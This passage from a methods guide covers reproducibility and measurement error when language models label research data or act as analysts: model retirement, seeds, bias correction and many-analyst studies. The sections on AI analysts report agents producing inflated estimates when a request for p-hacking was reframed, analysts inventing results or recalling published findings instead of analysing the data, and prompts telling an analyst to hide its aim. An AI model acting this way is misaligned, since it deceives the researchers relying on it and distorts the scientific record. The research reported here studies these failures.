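| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 41.0% | 95.5% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 61.5% | 88.1% | 26% |

Evertz and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. Together these imply that 37.5% of the posts in the dataset were labelled hateful, which gives the last column. A study of how common hate speech was would therefore have reported 35%, 16% or 26%, depending on the model version. Re-running one snapshot would not have revealed the problem, because gpt-4-0125-preview would probably have given an estimate close to 16% each time.

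The versions seem to have differed partly in what they classified as hate. GPT-4.1 classified one crude insult aimed at an unvaccinated person as toxic but not as hate against a group, whereas gpt-4-0613 classified it as hate. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably change such behaviour. Even so, anyone repeating the work needs to know which version the original researchers used. Of the 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 53 did not identify their models precisely enough, and none discussed the problem.

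### Hosted models that disappear

Nobody can now repeat the hate-speech comparison in full through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company shut down gpt-4-0125-preview on March 26, 2026 and scheduled gpt-4-0613 for shutdown on October 23. The current list gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1.

Many other studies face the same problem. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language research and found 20,575 that used closed models, which people cannot download, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026:

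- 71.6% of the 20,575 papers had used at least one model that its developer had withdrawn or planned to withdraw.
- 34.3% had used at least one model that was already unavailable.
- For 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from these companies was gone.

The second figure is probably much higher now. GPT-4, the most common closed model in the audit with 6,513 papers, was scheduled to shut down four months after the count. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. They often had to assign one retirement date to a whole family of models, so their counts are approximate for individual papers.

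Developers can retire a model before a paper that used it is published. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts. For 41.6% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model before publication or had set a retirement date within two years of it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared afterwards.

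These counts measure how many experiments people can no longer re-run, not how many findings are wrong. If the original team saved the model's outputs, other researchers can still check every later step of the analysis. They can also test the finding with another model, though a different answer might be due only to the change of model.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and sometimes less for specialised ones, but its own list gives only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Even six months would often be too short for a study that has to pass peer review. When a model is retired, customers also lose any versions they have trained further on their own data. OpenAI may sell some customers continued access to a retired model, but a researcher who wants to check one table in someone else's paper is unlikely to buy it.

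How long a researcher can use a model also depends on how they access it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the ChatGPT website and app on February 13 but keep it available to people who wrote programs to use it. Researchers who had typed questions into ChatGPT lost the model about 11 months before those who had used a program.

### Downloadable models

Researchers who use an open-weight model can download and keep its weights, so they don't lose access if the provider retires the model. The European Open Source AI Index calls such copies a "critical safeguard" for reproducibility. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights with the paper when a result must stay reproducible for a long time.

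The two audits of retired models illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot on Microsoft's cloud service to find model names in abstracts. OpenAI will shut down the same snapshot on its own service in January 2027. Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4 and repeated the work with Qwen, and the two models' results agreed 96.7% of the time. These models are open-weight, so anyone who keeps both sets of weights can repeat this check.

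Keeping the weights does not remove every source of variation. The rounding problems remain, although the researcher can now choose the hardware, number format and batch size. Users also often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which can change its outputs. Developers may update a downloadable model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues note that Microsoft did this with one of its Phi-3 models. However, Microsoft published test scores for both versions, and the website that hosts the model keeps the older files.

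A reproducible study of an open-weight model may also fail to answer the original question, because findings from a small model may not apply to a larger one. The median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest downloadable models. Developers also often keep their training data and code private, in which case outsiders can re-run the model but cannot reproduce its training.

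### Different training runs

Training also introduces variation. A developer usually starts with random weights and shows the model its examples in a random order. A random seed controls both, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model from the same data and code. Fixing the seed may not reproduce the model, because training can include additions whose order varies between runs. Thinking Machines identifies one such operation common in language model training.

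Models with almost the same test score can behave differently in use, which is a more serious problem than small differences in the scores themselves. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem "underspecification" in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and test score do not determine which of many equally good models the developer will get.

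Suppose that in one hospital's records, every patient with pneumonia has a cloudy patch on the X-ray and was scanned with a portable scanner, and neither is true of any other patient. One model might learn to recognise the patch and another the scanner, and both would score 100% on test data from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the first model would still work, but the second would flag every patient. The random seed used in training could determine which model the developer gets.

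D'Amour and colleagues found milder versions of this in real systems. For example, they trained several models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

Developers can look for such differences by training several models with different seeds and comparing them under the conditions of use. This is practical for a small predictor, but large language models cost so much to train that outside researchers usually have only one finished version to study. They therefore cannot measure how much their results depend on the training seed.

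### What a fixed seed hides

Determinism helps programmers find faults. If a deterministic program's output changes after an edit, the programmer knows that the edit caused the change. Determinism also lets an auditor reproduce the exact answer that a bank or hospital received.

But a fixed seed only repeats one random draw. Suppose a method's accuracy averages 80% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One seed might give 84%, and re-running the code with that seed will give 84% again. If researchers run two equally good methods once each, and both vary this much, the scores will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time. Choosing the best seed makes this worse, as Roth's comparison of leaks showed. With an AI analyst, a different draw can even lead to a different statistical method and conclusion.

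Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times with random sampling, then reporting the average and error bars. If researchers can do only one run at a temperature of zero, they advise using FP32. Averaging helped considerably in their own tests. For the DeepSeek model whose accuracy had varied by 9 points on AIME'24, the standard deviation across six hardware configurations was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 sampled runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

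Repeating a test on the same questions cannot show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. If a model would solve half of all problems of a certain kind, its score on a random 30 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, however often the researcher repeats the test.

A temperature of zero can also turn uncertainty into statistical bias. Suppose a model gives each of 100 borderline posts a 60% probability of being positive, and 60 of them really are. At a temperature of zero it labels all 100 as positive on every run, so 60 labels are right but the total is 40 too high. At a temperature of 1 it labels about 60 as positive, which is the correct total, but the labels change from run to run and only about 52 are right. A researcher who needs the total should use the probabilities, if the provider supplies them, or average over repeated runs at a temperature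 of 1.

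## Labelling research data with language models, and correcting the errors

Researchers who label texts with a language model usually want numbers for further analysis. They write a prompt that defines the categories, send the model each text and turn its answers into values, such as 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile". They then compare averages or run a regression as if these values were observations, though labels that stay the same on every run can still be wrong.

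In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers about labelling social-science data with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

### How accurate labels can give a false result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether party A's supporters post more hostile messages than party B's, and has 5,000 posts from each group. In both groups, 20% of the posts are actually hostile. The model labels 95% of each group's posts correctly, but its errors differ. It mostly mislabels non-hostile posts as hostile for party A and hostile posts as non-hostile for party B, perhaps because A's supporters swear in jest and B's express hostility through sarcasm.

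| Share of the party's posts | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless but labelled hostile | 4% | 1% |
| Hostile but labelled harmless | 1% | 4% |
| Labelled hostile | 23% | 17% |

The false gap of 6 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a significance test would strongly support a difference that does not exist. Adding more posts would shrink the standard error without removing the false gap.

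Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. In terms of the model's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR):

labelled share = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true share

If the labels have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% in both parties, they turn true shares of 30% and 20% into measured shares of 30.5% and 22%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but a true difference of zero would stay at zero.

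Equal error rates are a demanding condition. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that searches patients' records for a drug's side effects. Its error rate would have to be the same for patients who took the drug and those who did not, and for long and short hospital stays. Each model also has its own pattern of errors, so the choice of model can change the finding. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that researchers can easily miss such patterns if they report only overall accuracy.

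Labelling errors can also distort a result when the label is the explanatory variable. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and estimated how much more they paid. With the model's labels, the pay gap was 0.086 log points, or about 9%. After correction, it was 0.14 log points, or about 15%.

Researchers often check a model's labels by reading a sample of the texts it flagged and counting how many are right. That check would not have caught this problem, because nearly all the flagged postings were remote. But the model missed 55% of remote postings, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept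 the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

### A test of 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that people had already labelled. One task was to judge whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They gave the tasks to 18 language models, with at least five prompts per task and a temperature of zero, and obtained 13 million labels.

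They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and others on the models' labels. They treated the human result as correct and counted four types of error:

- A **Type I error** is a false positive: the model's labels give a significant difference where the human labels give none.
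- A **Type II error** is a missed effect: the human labels give a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- A **Type S error** is a wrong sign: both sets of labels give a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- A **Type M error** is a wrong magnitude: both give a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The table shows the Type I, Type II and Type S error rates for some of the models. The Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the Type II and Type S rates are shares of the hypotheses with a significant difference.

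| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, so the often-quoted figure of 31% is the chance of a wrong conclusion if half of a researcher's hypotheses are true. The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

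Larger models improved on smaller ones mainly by missing fewer real effects. GPT-4o produced false positives about as often as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was off by about 40% on average. Newer models probably label more accurately, but the table gives little reason to assume that false positives will disappear as models improve.

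The 31% figure has other limits. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the remaining texts may have been easier to label than usual. They also counted any change across the 0.05 threshold as an error, including one from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051. They report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

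A dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and prompt and report only the one that gives the desired result. This resembles p-hacking, except that the researcher manipulates the data instead of the analysis. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false positive. They could also hide a real effect in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

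These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The combinations are not fully independent, but the 94.4% still reflects the freedom to choose among them more than the quality of a typical model. With only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

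Researchers can give up this freedom by committing to a prompt and an analysis before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested this with seven configurations that had produced false results on an earlier model. Six of them did not produce false results on the first eligible model released afterwards.

### What predicted the errors

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. It explained only 15.4% of the variation, so most errors remained unpredictable. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for more than half of the explained variation, the task for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10%, and the accuracy of the labels for 8%. Near p = 0.05, the false-positive risk approached 70%.

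Prompt wording explained almost none of the variation in risk, with worked examples accounting for 0.1% of the explained variation and more detail for 0.01%. These figures somewhat understate the value of a good prompt, because the regression already included accuracy, which a better prompt can improve. But high accuracy did not guarantee a low risk, as several tasks with accuracy scores above 0.93 had risks above 50%. Agreement between human labellers did not predict the risk at all.

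Better wording may not help, partly because the model can be using a different concept from the dataset's. Researchers at Caltech asked models to explain terms such as "toxicity" in their own words and compared the answers with each dataset's official definition. Models labelled better when their explanations were close to the official definitions, but prompting did not reliably fix their mistakes.

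### Uncertainty that more texts cannot reduce

An honest researcher who uses one model and one prompt faces another problem. The usual standard error allows for the choice of texts, but not for the fact that another reasonable model or prompt would have given a different answer. In simplified form, the variance of an average label is:

variance = s²_text/N + s²_prompt/V + s²_model/M

N, V and M are the numbers of texts, prompts and models, and each s² is the variance from the corresponding source. If a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts positive, the usual standard error is about 0.5 points. But if that percentage varies between equally reasonable models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the full standard error is about 3 points, even with a million texts. Averaging three models would reduce it to about 1.8 points.

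Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated these components with a fuller version of the formula. In applications to AI safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In another test, language models judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and the goal was to estimate the average over all the judging models and prompts. The usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. More comparisons narrow the interval around the result for one combination of model and prompt, which can differ from the overall average.

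Messing also found that prompt wording mattered less than the choice of model. In the safety data, differences between the judging models accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from models responding differently to the same change of wording. These figures apply only to prompts that work. In a separate test of multiple-choice questions, one prompt lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from about 3% to 70%.

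Researchers can estimate the components in a small pilot study and then decide whether to pay for more texts, prompts or models. But averaging several models removes only the errors they don't share.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers need human reference labels to measure an error that models share. They can then use prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method, which for an average is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

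Let Y be the human label for a text and f the model's label, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The true share is the average of Y, and:

E[Y] = E[f] − E[f − Y]

The researcher can estimate E[f] from all the texts, because the model has labelled them all. The last term is the model's statistical bias, which the researcher can estimate from the texts that people have also labelled.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts positive. People also label a random sample of 500 texts, of which the model marks 32% positive and people mark 26%. The model's false positives make up 8% of the sample and its false negatives 2%, so its estimated bias is 6 points. The corrected estimate is:

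30% − (32% − 26%) = 24%

This is lower than the human figure of 26% because the sample seems to contain slightly more positive texts than the full collection. The model marks 32% of the sample positive but only 30% of all the texts.

The standard error has one part for the estimated bias and one for the model's average. The difference f − Y is +1 for 8% of the sample, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.06 and its average square is 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Therefore:

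standard error = √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.0146, or about 1.5 points

For the human labels alone, it is √(0.26 × 0.74/500) = 0.0196, or about 2.0 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| Human labels alone | 26% | 2.0 points | 22.2% to 29.8% |
| Corrected | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

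With human labels alone, the researcher would need about 900 to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The formula assumes that the 500 texts are not among the 10,000, but the standard error would be almost the same if they were.

A poor model can make the correction worse than useless. If the model disagreed with people on 25% of the texts, equally in both directions, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, more than for the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how well the model's labels predict the human ones:

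estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. For an average, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the best weight as:

λ = N/(N + n) × covariance(Y, f)/variance(f)

Here n is the number of texts with human labels, and N is the number with only model labels. In the example, λ is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 24.6% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

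The same approach works for regressions. In the comparison of the two parties, people could label 250 posts from each. On average they would find that the model's figure was 3 points too high for party A and 3 points too low for party B, so the corrected gap would be about zero, with a standard error of about 2 points.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a related method called design-based supervised learning. It corrects the label of each text before the regression, whereas prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate. It has three steps:

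1. The researcher chooses texts for people to label, and records the probability of choosing each one.
2. A second statistical model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. Its prediction for each text comes from a version trained on other texts.
3. The researcher calculates a corrected label for every text and uses these in the regression.

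For a text that people have labelled, the corrected label is:

prediction + (human label − prediction)/probability of choosing the text

For any other text, the corrected label is the prediction. In the example, people agreed with three-quarters of the model's positive labels, so the prediction for a text marked positive is 0.75. The chance of choosing a text for people to label is 500/10,000, or 0.05. If they label such a text positive, its corrected label is 0.75 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.75. If they label it negative, it is 0.75 − 0.75/0.05 = −14.25. These values make no sense for a single text, but three-quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second is 0.75, the correct average. Over all the texts, the method gives about 24.6%, nearly the same as the weighted version of prediction-powered inference.

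Its main practical advantage is that some texts can have a higher probability than others of being chosen for human labelling. A researcher can have people label more of the rare or difficult texts, and dividing by the probability prevents this from biasing the result.

Egami and colleagues showed that estimates need correcting even when the labels are good. In a simulated regression with 90% accurate labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on bills from the US Congress, their correction method gave an error 14% smaller than using human labels alone, and 31% smaller when the language model's prompt included five examples. Achieving the same reductions with human labels alone would take roughly 35% and 110% more of them.

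The original method corrected labels only when they were the outcome of a regression, not when they were an explanatory variable, as in the study of remote jobs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports that the R package dsl now corrects both. The guide lists two other packages, ppi_py and psps, as correcting outcomes only.

### What the corrections assume

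Both methods require researchers to choose the texts for human labelling at random, with known probabilities. If people label only the texts about which the model was least certain, its error rate in the sample will probably be higher than in the full collection. Design-based supervised learning cannot correct for this, because the other texts had no chance of being selected. Researchers must also use the same model and prompt for the sample and the full collection. This is harder to ensure with hosted models, because they can change while keeping the same name.

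The sample must also show where the errors occur. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studied how hostility spreads in online conversations and found that models' labels exaggerated some patterns. Correcting for the models' overall error rates did not fix the results, because the errors depended on a comment's place in the conversation. The paper recommends dividing the human-labelled sample by the conversational structure being studied. Farahat similarly sampled both flagged and unflagged postings from every group of similar jobs, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal those the model missed.

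The human labels must be trustworthy too, because a corrected estimate reflects what the human labellers would have said about all the texts and includes any error they share. In the study of remote jobs, an AI assistant read the sampled postings first, and Farahat made or settled every final judgement, with the salary hidden. When a person read postings with the salary visible, the relationship between the labels and pay was about three times as steep, though the evidence for this difference was inconclusive.

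### Whether corrections miss too many real effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels, including design-based supervised learning and a related method called confidence-driven inference. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no effect. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

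In the worked example, suppose the true share of positive texts is 24% and the researcher wants to know whether it differs from 21%. The corrected estimate would detect the difference just over half the time, and 500 human labels alone would detect it about a third of the time. The model's labels alone would detect it every time, but they would also show a difference if the true share were 21%, because the model would then label about 27% of texts positive. Much of the power that a correction appears to lose is therefore an effect of the model's bias.

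Baumann and colleagues accept that this trade-off is inherent in the statistics, not a fault in the methods. Their more serious challenge to the corrections is that human labels alone often did better. With 1,000 human labels and no language model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, the lowest on average of any approach they tested.

Other evidence supports these methods. According to the theory behind PPI++, a well-chosen weight makes the estimate "essentially never worse" than one from human labels alone, at least in large samples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test on four datasets in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. Prediction-powered inference had a smaller average error than human labels alone at every sample size they tried. Design-based supervised learning usually did better still, but on a dataset about misinformation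 it did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers could not identify why.

The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far the regression coefficients were from their correct values, and used at least 200 human labels because the methods were unstable with fewer. Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about significance, used as few as 25 human labels, and did not test prediction-powered inference in its original form. The evidence strongly favours correcting a model's labels over using them as they are. The evidence for preferring a correction to human labels alone is weaker, and depends on how accurate the model is and how many human labels there are. A researcher can compare the standard errors of these last two methods in a pilot study, but should choose between them before seeing which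 one gives a significant result.

### Validation without human labels

Trustworthy human labels are sometimes unavailable, because people get tired, interpret instructions differently and may delegate the work. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper that does not represent the Board's views, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks.

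Hansen proposes testing whether a label contains enough information to recreate the text. For example, a model labels a news article as negative and then writes many new passages from that label. Software measures how similar these passages are in meaning to the original article. The researcher rejects the label if the similarity is much lower than it would be for an article the model had written from the label "negative".

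A model could pass this test by making matching mistakes when it reads and writes, so Hansen adds two conditions. When the model writes a text from a label and then labels that text, it should give the same label. Texts written from different labels should also differ clearly in meaning. Larger and newer models met these conditions more often.

A model can still pass the test if it calls positive texts negative and negative texts positive, then reverses the labels again when it writes. Hansen considers this very unlikely. A more likely problem is that the similarity measure could make the same mistakes as the model, for example by treating a sarcastic compliment as similar to a sincere one. The test also does not estimate how far a model's 30% is from the true share, so it cannot replace the 500 human labels in the correction.

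## When AI analysts choose the method

Analysts can choose different methods even when a dataset has no errors. Human researchers who analyse the same data separately often reach different conclusions, and so do AI analysts.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data on football (soccer) referees and asked them to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

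Other many-analyst studies have found similar disagreement. In a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022), 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) attributes such differences to many reasonable decisions adding up, rather than to mistakes or a lack of expertise. But counting significant results can exaggerate the disagreement, as it can with replications.

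Few researchers have the resources for such studies. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) estimate that one finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years of labour. Their own version, with 150 AI analysts, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

### How data preparation split the answers

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave language models a task that might go to a junior analyst. The data covered 3,718 government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, with one file for each year from 2013 to 2024. The models had to write code that combined the files, identified reappointments, calculated each organisation's annual reappointment rate, regressed that rate on the number of appointments, and drew a chart.

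Cui and Alexander tested six models from three companies at four temperatures, giving them all five steps either at once or one at a time. They made ten attempts with each combination, 480 in total. Attempts with identical settings often gave different numbers, even at a temperature of zero. The estimated slopes formed distinct clusters, and some were positive while others were negative.

Most of the differences arose before the regression:

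- **Sorting.** The models had to mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had already appeared in the same post. Suppose the files list someone twice in one year, once marked as a reappointment and once not. If the unmarked record comes first, it stays unmarked and the total is one. If the marked record comes first, the code marks the second as well and the total is two.
- **Missing values.** About 1.5% of the records, or 56, do not name an organisation. One script may drop them, while another treats the blank as an organisation and so adds points to the regression.
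- **Files and dates.** Some models left out files or read the years differently.

Each set of choices leads to one exact answer, which explains why the estimates clustered. The differences between clusters seldom changed the conclusion, because most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human analysis had. A few single-prompt attempts could have led to the opposite conclusion.

Not all of these choices are defensible. Leaving out a year's file is a mistake, which an AI analyst might have noticed if it had inspected its results. The models in this experiment wrote their code without seeing what it produced, so a modern agent would probably make such mistakes less often than they did. The study provides less evidence about choices on which careful analysts would still disagree.

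### Five personas and an audit

Bertran and colleagues studied those choices with AI analysts that could run code, look at the results and revise their work. They used the referee data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a series of US election surveys. The analysts used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so that two analysts could not disagree merely because one reported a ratio and the other a difference.

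Four models did the work under five personas, which were different versions of the prompt.

| Persona | What the prompt told the analyst | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Analyse the data rigorously | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, but follow sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
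| Strong confirmation-seeking | Do the same, maximise the support by any means, and keep the aim out of the report | 57% |

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models. It read the whole record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored 13 aspects of the method. The researchers added this audit because some analysts in pilot runs had confidently reported results they had invented. Others had recalled the published findings about referees instead of analysing the data. In the main experiment, 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

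The disagreement remained after the audit. In the television-news task, the approved estimates ranged from negative to positive. The analysts had made different choices about control variables, the type of regression, the standard errors and whether to combine election years.

The persona also affected the conclusions. AI analysts supported the hypothesis 34 percentage points more often under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one in the television-news task, and 66 points more often in the programming task. The audit reduced the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

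These gaps measure how far a determined user can push an AI analyst, not how biased an ordinary run is. The difference between the negative and positive personas, which stated a belief but did not ask for a particular result, was modest. The auditor may also have favoured analyses that resembled its own. Sonnet's runs passed most often, at 82%, but the experiment cannot show whether they were better or just closer to how the auditor would have done the analysis.

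### Asking an agent to p-hack

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues tested whether two coding agents would p-hack. The agents analysed four published political-science datasets that showed little or no effect. When the researchers asked openly for significant results, the agents refused, calling this scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents worked through many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the study design left more choices open. Whether the agents refused therefore depended more on the wording of the request than on the task.

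Newer models are also affected. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT 5.5), running each agent 20 times with each prompt.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

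Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from about 19% to 26%. The agent mainly changed how it drew a conclusion from the estimates. With the neutral prompt, ten of its 20 conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring significant results for four of six outcomes, but only two did with the other prompt. A reviewer who checked only the regression results would have missed this change.

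There is less agreement about whether a stated belief alone can distort an analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and then diverged. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

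Few of these analyses had obvious faults. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 analyses. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, and for 78% of those 40, at least two of three reviewers found no major error.

Alizadeh and colleagues also told their agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy, but found no detectable shift in the estimates. The difference may come from what the two teams measured. Miao's agents saw 100 results and reported one, so a belief had many chances to influence the choice, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models. There is therefore stronger evidence that an explicit request can influence agents than that a belief alone will.

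Instructions to be critical can also distort a report. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of results and varied the instructions. When they asked for brutal criticism of a study with a real effect, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. When they asked for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 responses overstated the evidence, but mostly by claiming too confidently that there was no effect. The experiment used only four fixed summaries, and another language model judged the responses, so these rates may not apply to other data.

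### Thirty plans for one quantum experiment

*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, November 2026) measured planning and calculation separately. The study used an AI analyst to study light from atomic-scale defects in diamond and silicon carbide. These defects may be useful in quantum networks. Given a description of an experiment, the AI searched the literature, planned which physical models to compare, wrote the code and ranked the models by how well they explained the measurements.

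The researchers generated 30 plans from the same description for each of two experiments, and compared the plans in pairs using an overlap score:

F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the first plan + items in the second plan)

Two plans that each list five physical models and have three in common score 0.6. Identical plans score 1.

| What they compared | AI model | Diamond | Silicon carbide |
|---|---|---|---|
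| Physical models to test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Methods of analysis | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The plans shared core ideas but differed in the details, and Fable 5, the newer model, was not much more consistent. The papers the agents read overlapped even less, with scores between 0.30 and 0.41.

Kleidermacher and colleagues then fixed one plan for each experiment and had the agent carry it out 35 times. With Sonnet, the middle half of the estimates for each physical quantity spanned less than 1.8% of the median in the diamond experiment and less than 0.06% in the silicon carbide experiment, with some outliers. Most of the variation therefore came from planning. But all 35 analyses would share any mistake in their plan, and the overlap scores do not measure how much the physical estimates would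 have changed under a different plan.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

When several analyses are defensible, a researcher can run a multiverse analysis, which tries every combination of a chosen set of options and reports all the results. Each combination is called a specification, and a specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one.

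Suppose researchers want to know whether tutoring raises pupils' test scores. They could use a national test or the school's own, keep or drop pupils who were often absent, and either adjust for earlier marks or not. These choices give eight possible specifications. If each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, it must exceed 4.9 points to be significantly above zero.

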